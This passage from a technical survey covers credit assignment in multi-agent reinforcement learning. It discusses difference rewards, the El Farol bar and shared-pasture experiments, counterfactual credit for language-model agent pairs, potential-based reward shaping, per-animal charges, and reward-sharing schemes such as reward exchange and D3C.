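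A fixed default takes less computation, but the choice of default matters. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari studied 100 agents that each chose three of four music formats. G was higher when neighbours shared formats they liked and when many agents used the same format. A default of no formats, equivalent to removing the agent, gave much worse results than a default of all four. The variance formula suggests this is because the counterfactual with all four formats probably follows G more closely, since an agent with three formats is more like one with four than one with none.

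### The bar experiment

An experiment based on the El Farol bar problem, a well-known puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar, compared D with the team reward and equal shares. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to attend a bar every week. If x agents attend on a night, its value is

x exp(−x/6)

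and G is the sum over the week. A night is worth most with six attendees, and its value falls towards zero as the crowd grows. Since there are four times as many agents as the seven nights can hold comfortably, the best plan is to sacrifice one night. Six agents attend on each of six nights, and the other 132 all go on the seventh.

Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for every night and usually chose a night with a high estimate. Over fifty runs, agents trained on D reached the optimum. Agents trained on the team reward also reached it, but took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long. In a second version, where only one night had any value, agents trained on the team reward took 1,250 weeks, more than four times as long as those trained on D.

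When attendees split each night's value equally, performance got worse as the agents learned. On a night with x attendees, each one's share is exp(−x/6), which is larger on less crowded nights, so agents spread out until 24 attend every night. G is then 3.1, compared with an optimum of 13.2. In the version with one valuable night, everyone tries to attend that night, and its value almost disappears.

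D avoids this because adding one more agent to a huge crowd does almost no harm. An agent that joins the crowd of 132 receives a reward very close to zero, but one that becomes the seventh on a good night receives −0.03. So the agents in the crowd have no reason to leave.

Wolpert and Tumer also calculated how much more learnable D is than G when the agents are spread evenly over the week. They give a ratio of about 11, but their formula yields about 23 for 168 agents. Part of the advantage comes from the six nights the agent does not attend, which drop out of D. The rest comes from the agent's own night, where most of the other attendees' effect appears in both terms and cancels. An agent can also calculate its D from attendance on its own night alone, whereas G requires attendance on all seven.

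### When an agent's effects remain in the counterfactual

The proof at the start of this section requires that the subtracted term not depend on the agent's action. This condition fails if the agent influences others and the counterfactual leaves that influence in place. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer designed a second experiment to study this problem, in which each "leader" had two "followers" that always attended on the leader's night.

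Suppose there are two nights, and a group of three is worth 1 on night 1 and 0 on night 0. The formula for G also assigns a value, say 2, to the impossible case where the leader attends on night 0 and the followers attend on night 1. If the group attends on night 1 and the designer resets only the leader to night 0, the leader's D is 1 − 2 = −1. If the group attends on night 0, the leader's D is 0, so the leader learns to choose the worse night. If the designer resets the followers too, D is 1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, which correctly favors night 1.

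With values chosen to make this failure as bad as possible, groups that left out the followers performed badly at first and then got worse. The researchers then had the system look for agents whose attendance was correlated and put them in groups of three that shared a difference reward. After regrouping at week 500, performance quickly rose to the optimum. With random values, regrouping at week 2,000 lowered performance before bringing it to the optimum.

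Wolpert and Tumer's general rule is to reset everything the agent's action affects, including later events. The resulting situation doesn't have to be physically possible, so the designer doesn't need to simulate what would have happened without the agent. But the designer must know or estimate what the agent affects.

### Results in the pasture and in the nine-pasture game

Mannion and colleagues compared D with the team reward in both versions of the pasture. All agents start each episode with no animals, and the default is for an agent to keep the number it had in the previous step. In the one-step game, the default is therefore the same as the agent being absent.

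| Reward | G, one-step game | Animals, one-step game | G, twelve-step game | Animals, twelve-step game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 79,367 | 81.1 | 78,657 | 82.8 |
| Difference reward | 78,821 | 79.3 | 79,207 | 81.6 |

D learned faster in both games, but the final results were very close. The team reward finished slightly ahead in the one-step game and D in the twelve-step game, and both differences were statistically significant. The pasture is a fairly easy test for the team reward because 20,000 episodes give an agent enough trials to distinguish neighbouring actions. The previous section estimated that this takes about 610 trials of each action.

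In the twelve-step game, an agent's number at each step becomes its default for the next, so an agent that never changes its number after the first step receives a D of zero from then on. The two-line proof no longer covers the whole episode, because each choice also affects the next step's D. But if the other agents keep their numbers steady, each subtracted term equals the previous step's G, and with a discount factor below 1 the agent still does best by making G as high as possible at every step.

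The same researchers also designed a harder game, with nine pastures in a three-by-three grid. Each of 100 agents controls a herd. The agents start in groups of 25 on the middle pasture of each side, and in each episode they make one move, either staying or going one pasture up, down, left or right. A pasture with x herds is worth x exp(−x/4), the same kind of curve as in the bar problem, and G is the total over all nine. At the optimum, eight pastures have four herds each and the ninth has the remaining 68, which get almost nothing.

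In this game, L is the whole value of the agent's pasture instead of a share of it. Mannion and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes, repeated the experiment fifty times and averaged G over the last 1,000 episodes.

| Reward or behaviour | G | Share of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 11.77 | 1.00 |
| Difference reward | 9.68 | 0.82 |
| Team reward | 7.23 | 0.61 |
| Random moves | 6.95 | 0.59 |
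| Local reward | 6.26 | 0.53 |

Agents trained on L again did worse than random. On a crowded pasture, L rises when herds leave, so the agents move to quieter pastures until the crowding is about even. An even spread would give a G of 6.22, almost exactly the result for L. The team reward did only slightly better than random, probably because each of the 100 agents had too little influence on G to learn from it in the time available. D and the team reward have the same equilibria, so the gap between their results, 9.68 and 7.23, must come from how well the agents learned.

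### Why a factored reward can still lead to a poor equilibrium

Agents with a factored reward can still get stuck where no single agent can raise G but several could by moving together, as the two agents at sites X and Z did. Tumer and Wolpert compare this to a point that is a maximum along every axis but not along a diagonal.

The nine-pasture game has such a point. Suppose 20 herds remain on each of the four starting pastures, and each of the other five pastures has four. G is then 7.90, or 67% of the optimum. A herd on a crowded pasture has a D of −0.030. If it moved to a neighbouring pasture with four herds, its D would be −0.039, so it stays. A herd on an uncrowded pasture has a D of 0.054 and would also get a lower D by choosing differently.

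The optimum requires 64 herds to move to the central pasture and sacrifice it. The first herd to move would lower both G and its own D by 0.009. If 32 herds moved there together, leaving four on each of two starting pastures, G would rise by 1.2, but D does not reward any single agent for starting such a move. Equilibria like this one may account for part of D's 18% shortfall, although some of it could come from unfinished learning.

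The bar problem has almost the same value curve, but D reached the optimum there because agents can choose any night. If two nights are badly overcrowded, an agent on the less crowded one does less harm by joining the larger crowd, so moving raises its D. The crowds therefore merge, and every pure equilibrium is optimal. In the nine-pasture game, a herd cannot move from one starting pasture to another, so several crowds can persist.

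Changing the default action cannot remove a bad equilibrium, because every difference reward has the same equilibria as G. The designer has to change how the agents explore, give them a way to coordinate their moves, or use a reward with different equilibria.

### Estimating the counterfactual

D is easy to calculate when G has a known formula. In the pasture, an agent needs only the total number of animals and how many of them are its own. In many systems, however, the designer can observe G only for the joint action that the agents actually took.

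One option is to simulate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that each agent needs its own counterfactual simulation, so twenty agents need twenty extra runs for every joint action. If the simulator involves chance, the designer can reduce the noise by using the same random numbers in the actual and counterfactual runs. For example, if weather shifts a pasture's total gain by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5,000, and the weather is drawn independently for each run, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of about 7,070 from the weather alone. Using the same weather in both runs removes that noise. This technique is decades old in simulation research, and *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) applies it to assigning credit when training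 language-model agents.

Another option is to learn an approximation of G from experience. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) trains a neural network to predict the team's reward from the state and the joint action, then uses the network's predictions to calculate the average that the aristocrat utility subtracts. This takes one prediction per possible action for each agent, so the number of predictions does not grow with the number of joint actions. The paper reports significantly better results than other methods of the same type, particularly with more agents.

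Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, learns long-run returns instead of immediate rewards. During training, a single network called a critic estimates Q(s, z), the return that follows if the agents take joint action z in state s. Each agent then learns from

Aᵢ = Q(s, z) − Σ πᵢ(b) Q(s, (z₋ᵢ, b))

where πᵢ(b) is the probability that the agent's present policy gives to action b. This is the aristocrat utility with Q in place of G. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent i, so a single pass through the network gives every value in the formula. Once training is over, the agents no longer need the critic.

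Averaging over the agent's own policy creates a difficulty for Q-learning, because the reward changes whenever the policy does. COMA avoids this by using a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions in proportion to the rewards that follow them. If B is the subtracted average, its expected effect on the adjustment is

Σ πᵢ(b) ∇ log πᵢ(b) × B = B × ∇ Σ πᵢ(b) = B × ∇1 = 0

The subtraction therefore reduces noise without changing the average direction of the policy update. In a version of StarCraft where each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings, COMA did significantly better on average than other methods with a critic. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield. COMA is guaranteed to converge only to a local optimum, for much the same reason that D can lead to a poor equilibrium.

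Castellini and colleagues argue that a reward network is easier to train than COMA's critic because the immediate reward for a given state and joint action stays the same throughout training, while the return changes as the agents' policies change. They also state that their method converges to a local optimum, but the proof has a gap because it treats the whole sum of subtracted averages as independent of the agent's current action, even though the later averages depend on states that this action helped bring about.

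This gap matters when actions have lasting effects. Suppose one action leads to a state where the team will receive 10 whatever the agents do, and the alternative leads to a state where it will receive 0. The later difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0 in the better state and 0 − 0 = 0 in the worse one, so the agent has no incentive to choose the better state. More generally, each later difference reward averages zero over the agent's own policy, so agents learn to consider only the immediate reward. This is harmless in the pasture, where overgrazing does no lasting damage. If the damage lasted, COMA's critic would be the safer choice, because its estimates include later rewards.

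### Crediting language-model agents

For language models, the counterfactual is what the team would have produced without one agent's text. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (CCPO; Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pairs of agents that solve math problems. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. The Solver also answers the problem without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone, rescaled for training.

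A Thinker that adds nothing therefore gets no credit for a correct answer, whereas a shared reward would reinforce its behaviour. Subtracting the score of the Solver's unaided answer does not bias the Thinker's learning, because that answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The same calculation is impossible for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no final answer. Li and colleagues instead reward the Solver with a combination of the pair's score and its own unaided score, so only the Thinker gets a true difference reward.

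They trained four pairs of small open models with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500 and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Base model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
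| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

The evidence that CCPO helps is modest. It did better on MATH500 for all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. The changes on AMC23 are larger in percentage points but amount to four to six problems. Over all the problem sets in this comparison, CCPO scored higher in 13 cases and lower in 5. With a second training algorithm, it was higher in 7 cases, lower in 5 and equal in 3, and one model's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward because it had to check extra answers.

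The Thinker's limited influence may be one reason. When Li and colleagues removed it after training, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the three pairs they tested. On most problems, the Solver does equally well with or without the Thinker, so the Thinker's credit on those problems is zero.

CCPO works for a chain of two agents, but the counterfactual is harder to construct in longer conversations. If a designer deletes one message and keeps all the later replies, those replies were still influenced by it, just as the followers' attendance still reflected their leader's choice. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method, C3, that avoids this by generating several alternative messages at the same point and continuing the conversation from each one to a final score. Zhang notes that the computation required grows with the length of the conversation and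 the number of messages.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose replaying a conversation up to the removed agent's first turn, then letting the remaining agents write new messages. They would repeat this for every possible group of agents to calculate Shapley values, which, unlike difference rewards, add up to the team's score. They have not tested the proposal in experiments.

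## Adding guidance that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Agents trained on a difference reward can still settle in a poor equilibrium, as the herds in the nine-pasture game probably did. A designer often has some idea of a better joint policy, such as crowding most herds onto one pasture, and can encourage it through reward shaping, which adds a bonus to the reward. However, agents may learn to collect the bonus instead of doing the task.

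In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row that lead to a goal. Every move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move between positions, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so an agent that steps back and forth gains 1 every two moves. Without discounting, an agent that does this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

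### Making the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such loops. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Despite the name, Φ is not the potential of a potential game, because it depends on the state and the designer can choose it freely.

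Suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The table shows the bonuses for an agent that goes straight to the goal.

| Move | Φ before | Φ after | F | F discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.700 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.160 |
| Third | 6 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.701 |
| Fourth, to the goal | 9 | 0 | −9.0 | −6.561 |
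| Total | | | | 0 |

The agent receives encouragement on the way and pays it all back at the end. For an episode of N moves, the general formula is

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γᴺΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), with n = N

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. If the last potential is zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent cannot change where it started, so its best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of bonus has this guarantee.

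Potential-based shaping can change which policy is best if an episode's final state has a nonzero potential. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example where an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 100 and the other with none. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes the problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that final states include any state in which the designer cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps.

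The same mistake could hide the conflict in the one-step pasture game. Suppose the state with four animals has a potential of 4,000 and the designer forgets to cancel it at the end. With γ = 0.9, an agent that grazes four animals keeps a bonus of 3,600. Grazing six instead of four earns an agent at most 2,000 more, so grazing four would become the dominant choice.

### What changes with several agents

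*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the guarantee to Markov games. In their proof, Devlin and Kudenko hold the policies of all agents but one fixed. Shaping changes the remaining agent's return by −Φ(s₀) whatever policy it follows, so its best responses stay the same. This holds for each agent in turn, so the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. Grześ notes a separate proof that each agent can have its own potential function.

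Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe route, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, the agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. The safe route and successful coordination are both equilibria. Miscoordination is not, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe route.

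Over 100 runs, agents without shaping learned to coordinate 72% of the time. This rose to 100% when the potentials increased along the path to coordination, and fell to 0% when the highest potential was on the miscoordinated state. With these misleading potentials, the agents took the safe route. They learned to miscoordinate only when the bonuses were not potential-based. Misleading potential-based shaping thus kept the agents from the better equilibrium but did not create a new one.

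The potential influences learning much as a starting belief would. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives shaping bonuses with one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value in state s. Given the same experiences, both learners update their Q-values by the same amounts. Within a state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action, so the usual ways of choosing actions give the same choices. Devlin and Kudenko showed that this also holds for independent learners in a group. A single learner that explores enough eventually corrects a poor starting belief. In a group, however, the belief affects what every agent experiences early on, and by the time one agent has corrected it, the others may have settled on policies that make playing its part in a poor equilibrium its best choice.

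The equivalence also means that a good potential can fail if it doesn't suit the initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using each state's true optimal value as its potential, which should be the best guidance. With initial Q-values of 0, the agent quickly learned a good route. With values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. High initial values make the agent try every action before it follows the guidance, while low ones let it keep choosing the first poor action it tries.

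These results mean that shaping can help agents in the pasture reach one of the optimal equilibria sooner under the team reward. Under L, overgrazing remains the only equilibrium, so shaping alone cannot make a selfish game cooperative.

### States, actions and counterfactuals as hints

A potential over states can reward an agent for being somewhere but cannot directly recommend an action. Mannion and colleagues therefore also tested potentials over pairs of states and actions, using a method called look-ahead advice:

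F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The learned Q-value of an action now comes out lower by that action's potential. Because potentials differ between actions, the agent has to add them back by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). With this correction, the optimal policy of a single agent is again unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko expected the result to extend to several agents but did not prove it. The extension seems straightforward, since an agent whose companions keep to fixed policies faces a single-agent problem.

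The potential can also be the counterfactual term that a difference reward subtracts, so the designer doesn't have to invent a hint. This method, called counterfactual as potential, sets Φ(s) = G(z₋ᵢ) and adds the resulting F to G or L. The potential changes as the other agents change their behaviour, but Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning.

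### Good and bad hints in the two grazing games

Mannion and colleagues gave the twenty pasture agents three hand-written hints. The fair hint assigns a potential of 4,000 to grazing four animals. The opportunistic hint assigns 1,000 per animal while the pasture is below capacity and zero otherwise. The greedy hint assigns 6,000 to grazing six animals. The table shows G in the one-step game, where the optimum is 80,000.

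| Hint | Team reward, state hint | Team reward, action hint | L, state hint | L, action hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 79,355 | 79,560 | 52,456 | 79,559 |
| Opportunistic | 77,468 | 78,488 | 71,393 | 49,172 |
| Greedy | 79,309 | 65,744 | 50,630 | 49,198 |
| Counterfactual | 78,295 | not tested | 77,691 | not tested |

Without hints, the agents averaged 79,367 under the team reward and 51,617 under L. The team reward already worked so well that hints could hardly improve on it. The greedy hint did almost no harm as a state potential, but as an action potential it raised the herd to about 101 animals.

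The nine-pasture game leaves more room for improvement, because the team reward alone reaches only 7.23 out of a possible 11.77. Each hint in this game has a potential of 10. The first assigns agents to pastures in the optimal arrangement. The second directs all 100 agents to the middle pasture, which is right for 68 of them. The third assigns places that spread the herds evenly, and the fourth favours pastures that are already slightly overcrowded.

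| Hint | Team reward, state hint | Team reward, action hint | L, state hint | L, action hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal places | 10.25 | 11.73 | 6.23 | 11.74 |
| Middle pasture | 10.50 | 0.47 | 6.26 | 0.45 |
| Even spread | 8.31 | 6.43 | 6.23 | 6.32 |
| Overcrowded pastures | 6.22 | 5.06 | 4.91 | 6.72 |
| Counterfactual | 7.71 | not tested | 6.44 | not tested |

The difference between state and action potentials was largest for the middle-pasture hint. With the team reward, the hint scored 10.50 as a state potential, well above the 9.68 from difference rewards, but only 0.47 as an action potential. Mannion and colleagues explain that an action hint pushes every agent directly towards the middle, while a state hint affects only agents that arrive there. They recommend testing both versions of any hint.

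Their algorithm may be another reason. It gives the state bonus when a herd arrives and deducts it in an extra step at the end of the episode, so the agents overvalue the middle pasture at first and learn about the deduction gradually. This can draw many herds to the middle together, even though no single herd had a reason to go first, and G then gives some of them a reason to leave. The optimum is an equilibrium under the team reward, so the theorem allows this kind of help.

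Under L, the fixed state hints had almost no effect in this game. Three of them scored between 6.23 and 6.26, compared with 6.26 for L alone. The theorem predicts this too, since the selfish equilibria are still there.

Unlike difference rewards, a hand-written hint doesn't require the designer to have a formula for G. But the designer does need to know roughly what a good joint policy looks like, and the best scores came from hints that already contained the answer.

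### Why the fair hint stopped selfish agents overgrazing

In the pasture game, selfish agents with the fair action hint reached 79,559, or 99% of the optimum. This conflicts with the theory, because grazing six animals is the dominant choice under L and look-ahead advice should leave it dominant. Mannion and colleagues conclude that the hint can guide even self-interested agents to the optimum, but they do not discuss the conflict.

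The guarantee concerns agents that have finished learning, but the published settings make it unlikely that training for only 20,000 episodes explains the result. Suppose the other nineteen agents graze four animals each. The learned value of grazing four is 4,000 − 4,000 = 0, and adding the hint back brings it to 4,000. Grazing six earns 5,820 and has no hint. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an initial value of 0, the estimated value of grazing six passes 4,000 on the sixth try. Random exploration alone would make each agent try six animals about 120 times during training.

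The agents were also not drifting slowly towards grazing six animals each. Over the last 2,000 episodes, they grazed an average of 79.69 animals between them. If all twenty had always grazed four except when exploring at random, the average would have been 79.70.

More likely, the hint did not fully cancel in the experiment and acted as a lasting bonus. Any remaining bonus above 2,000 would make four the dominant choice. Mannion and colleagues describe the end-of-episode deduction only for a state potential in the nine-pasture game, so it is unclear how they handled it for action hints. Their state version of the fair hint behaved as the theorem predicts, with agents grazing 116.5 animals on average.

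The nine-pasture results support the same conclusion. With the team reward and the middle-pasture action hint, G was 0.47, so nearly all the herds must usually have gone to the middle. That is not an equilibrium, because a single herd could raise G by about 0.78 by staying on its starting pasture. The optimal arrangement is not an equilibrium under L either, yet selfish agents given the action hint for it scored 11.74.

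Slow learning is more plausible as an explanation for some other results. The greedy action hint lowered G under the team reward, where an agent may need hundreds of tries to notice the effect of one animal. With the counterfactual as potential, selfish agents reached 77,691 in the one-step game but only 63,622 in the twelve-step game, where about 107 animals were on the pasture. The potential is about 76,000 when the others graze four animals each, while a fifth animal earns its owner only 925. If the agents had to learn the deduction in an extra step, as in the nine-pasture game, an error of about 1.4% in their estimate would be enough to hide that gain.

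A company that owns all the agents may not care why the fair hint worked. But it should treat the hint as a change to the reward, and check the trained agents by retraining one on L without the hint. The reason matters more if the agents belong to twenty shepherds, because a shepherd could earn more by removing the hint from their own agent.

### Redistributing the team reward over agents and time

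Shaping can also break up a team reward that arrives only at the end of a long episode. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, TAR², that learns to divide this reward among the individual steps, and then divides each step's share among the agents. Its neural network has two alternating parts. One compares moments in the episode to find those that influenced the result, and the other compares the agents. Each agent can then learn from its own rewards with an ordinary single-agent algorithm.

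TAR² is meant to reduce the noise that other agents' contributions add to each agent's updates. Kapoor and colleagues report that it made learning faster and more stable, and that single-agent algorithms using it did at least as well as established multi-agent methods. Their tests included a simplified version of StarCraft battles and a football simulator.

They also prove that some redistributions of this kind are equivalent to potential-based shaping and therefore preserve the optimal policies. This guarantee depends on the potential-based form; budget balance alone is not enough, as the pasture's local rewards show.

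A designer can test a learned redistribution by comparing complete episodes that start in the same state. If the redistribution is equivalent to shaping, an agent's redistributed return minus the team's return must be the same in every such episode, because the shaping terms total −Φ(s₀). The pasture's local reward fails this test. When all agents graze four animals, L − G is 4,000 − 80,000 = −76,000 for each agent. When one agent adds a fifth, that agent's L − G is 4,925 − 79,785 = −74,860. The difference, 1,140, is the loss the fifth animal causes the other agents.

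## Changing incentives when agents keep their own goals

If the pasture's agents belong to twenty shepherds, L is the shepherds' income. The designer cannot replace it but can adjust it with charges or payments. The shepherds can also agree to share what they earn. Unlike the hints in the previous section, these measures can change the equilibria.

### Charging for animals and for harm

The simplest measure is a fixed charge of c per animal. Suppose every agent grazes four. A fifth animal would raise its owner's income by 925, so adding it isn't profitable if c is at least 925. Removing one of the four would lower the owner's income by 1,000 and save c, so the owner keeps it if c is at most 1,000. Larger changes don't tighten these limits, since two extra animals earn 1,820, or 910 each. Four animals each is therefore an equilibrium for any charge from 925 to 1,000. Between those limits,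 every pure equilibrium has exactly 80 animals, although some agents may have more than others.

The lower limit on the charge rises when herds are smaller, because an owner with few animals bears less of the damage from one more. If forty agents graze two animals each, a third animal earns its owner 955, so a charge of 950 no longer prevents it. The most an agent can gain by adding an animal to a full pasture is 985, when it has no animals there yet. A charge between 985 and 1,000 therefore works however the agents divide the 80 places.

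A charge of 950 leaves each shepherd with 200 out of 4,000, less than the 2,400 they would earn by overgrazing. The designer can divide each shepherd's payments among the other nineteen, since refunding them to the shepherd who paid would cancel the charge. A shepherd's refund then does not depend on their own herd size, so the limits on c stay the same. The payments and refunds add up to zero, and everyone earns 4,000.

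The designer can also charge each agent for the harm it actually does, which is the others' total income without the agent minus their total income with it. Because the pasture's local rewards add up to G, the agent keeps

Lᵢ − [G(z₋ᵢ) − Σ Lⱼ(z)] = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ) = Dᵢ(z)

where the sum covers all agents except i. An exact charge for harm thus turns a self-interested agent's income into the difference reward. When all agents graze four animals, nobody owes anything, but an agent that adds a fifth owes 1,140, more than the 925 it gains. Economists know this payment rule as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, and Garrido-Merchán matches it with the counterfactual term in reinforcement learning.

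Paying for restraint gives the same incentives as a charge. If the designer pays 950 for each animal a shepherd keeps off the pasture, up to six, the fifth animal again costs its owner 950. But the designer has to pay 38,000 when everyone grazes four. *Preventing the tragedy of the commons through punishment of over-consumers* (2012) found in a population model that rewards for under-consumers were unlikely to prevent overuse by themselves. Combining them with penalties worked better, but the amounts had to suit the current mix of consumers.

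### Sharing rewards

An agent that cares about the others needs no charge. Suppose its reward is

Rᵢ = Lᵢ + λ Σ Lⱼ

where the sum again covers the other agents, and λ is the weight on their rewards. The fifth animal changes Rᵢ by 925 − 1,140λ, so λ must be at least 925/1,140, or about 0.81, to stop it. This reward is the earlier mix L + wG on a different scale, with λ = w/(1 + w). The earlier table for w = 1 therefore also describes shepherds who value a neighbour's income half as much as their own. They would still put 96 animals on the pasture.

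A company can train such concern into its own agents, but Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, point out that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt it. They propose reward exchange, in which agents commit in advance to pay each other fixed proportions of their future rewards. In the simplest version, each of n agents keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others:

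Rᵢ′ = s Rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ Rⱼ

In the pasture, the fifth animal stops being worthwhile when 925s ≤ 1,140(1 − s)/19, or s ≤ 0.061, which is only slightly above the 1/20 that would amount to a team reward.

Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is still a dominant action, which is a stricter condition than cooperation being an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, defecting against a cooperator raises an agent's reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's by 4, so cooperation is an equilibrium up to s = 0.8. Defecting against a defector raises the agent's reward by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, so cooperation is dominant only up to s = 0.6.

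They also let agents give different proportions of their rewards to different partners. In some of the games they analysed, the right pattern of transfers kept cooperation from becoming harder as the number of players grew. In others, many players had to share almost all of their rewards.

This calculation requires a table of payoffs, which larger systems don't have. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents instead. They first trained selfish agents, then lowered s in stages and continued training to see when the agents stopped acting selfishly. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly when fewer remain nearby and never regrow in a patch that has been stripped. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some of the seven agents spend time cleaning a river. The table gives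 the average total reward over five runs.

| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

They chose the largest share whose result was not statistically worse than the best one, which gave an estimated level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The second estimate is rough because it excludes 0.29 based on a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

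When Willis and colleagues trained agents that had not first learned selfish habits with others, they got the best results in both games from the estimated level rather than the team reward. They suggest that agents learn more easily when they keep more of their own reward. Agents without those earlier habits also learned to cooperate when they kept a slightly larger share, though more slowly, so the level depends partly on where training starts.

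In their third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing did not help. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones gains again later, when the others eat the new ones. Even a selfish agent therefore does better with green mushrooms. Agents trained with all five players from the start almost always ate red ones, because the benefit of eating green ones arrived many steps later. This was a failure of learning, although it looked like a conflict between L and G. Agents that met the other players gradually did learn to eat green mushrooms.

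### Why agents may not learn to give

Some researchers also let agents decide for themselves when to pay each other, by giving them an extra action that transfers reward to another agent. A shepherd who pays a neighbour 925 to leave the fifth animal at home saves only 60, so the payment isn't worth making alone. The neighbour's nineteen fellow shepherds would together save 1,140, so they could contribute about 49 each and still come out ahead. But each would do better by letting the other eighteen pay, which creates a new social dilemma.

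Agents can struggle to learn to give gifts, even when giving is worthwhile. The giver loses reward immediately and benefits only after the recipient has learned to behave differently, so an independent learner may stop giving before the recipient responds. LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) addresses this by calculating how a gift will change what the recipient learns. However, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) note in *D3C* that this requires each agent to have access to every other agent's policy and returns. LIO also doesn't guarantee that the rewards recipients gain equal the rewards givers lose.

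Gemp and colleagues tried a scheme in which each agent chose how much of the others' losses to take on. It made little progress in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they dropped it. In the version they kept, each agent chooses which other agents will bear part of its loss. Its loss falls immediately, and the agents that take on part of it have a reason to reduce it. They compare this to stealing, since the other agents can't refuse.

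### How D3C adjusts the shares

D3C, short for decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise, works with losses, which are negative rewards. Agents keep a table of weights, called the mixing matrix A. Agent i controls row i, where Aᵢⱼ is the fraction of its loss that it passes to agent j. The weights in a row are never negative and add up to 1. Agent i then learns from a mixed loss, the sum of what all the agents pass to it:

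fᵢᴬ = Σ Aⱼᵢ fⱼ

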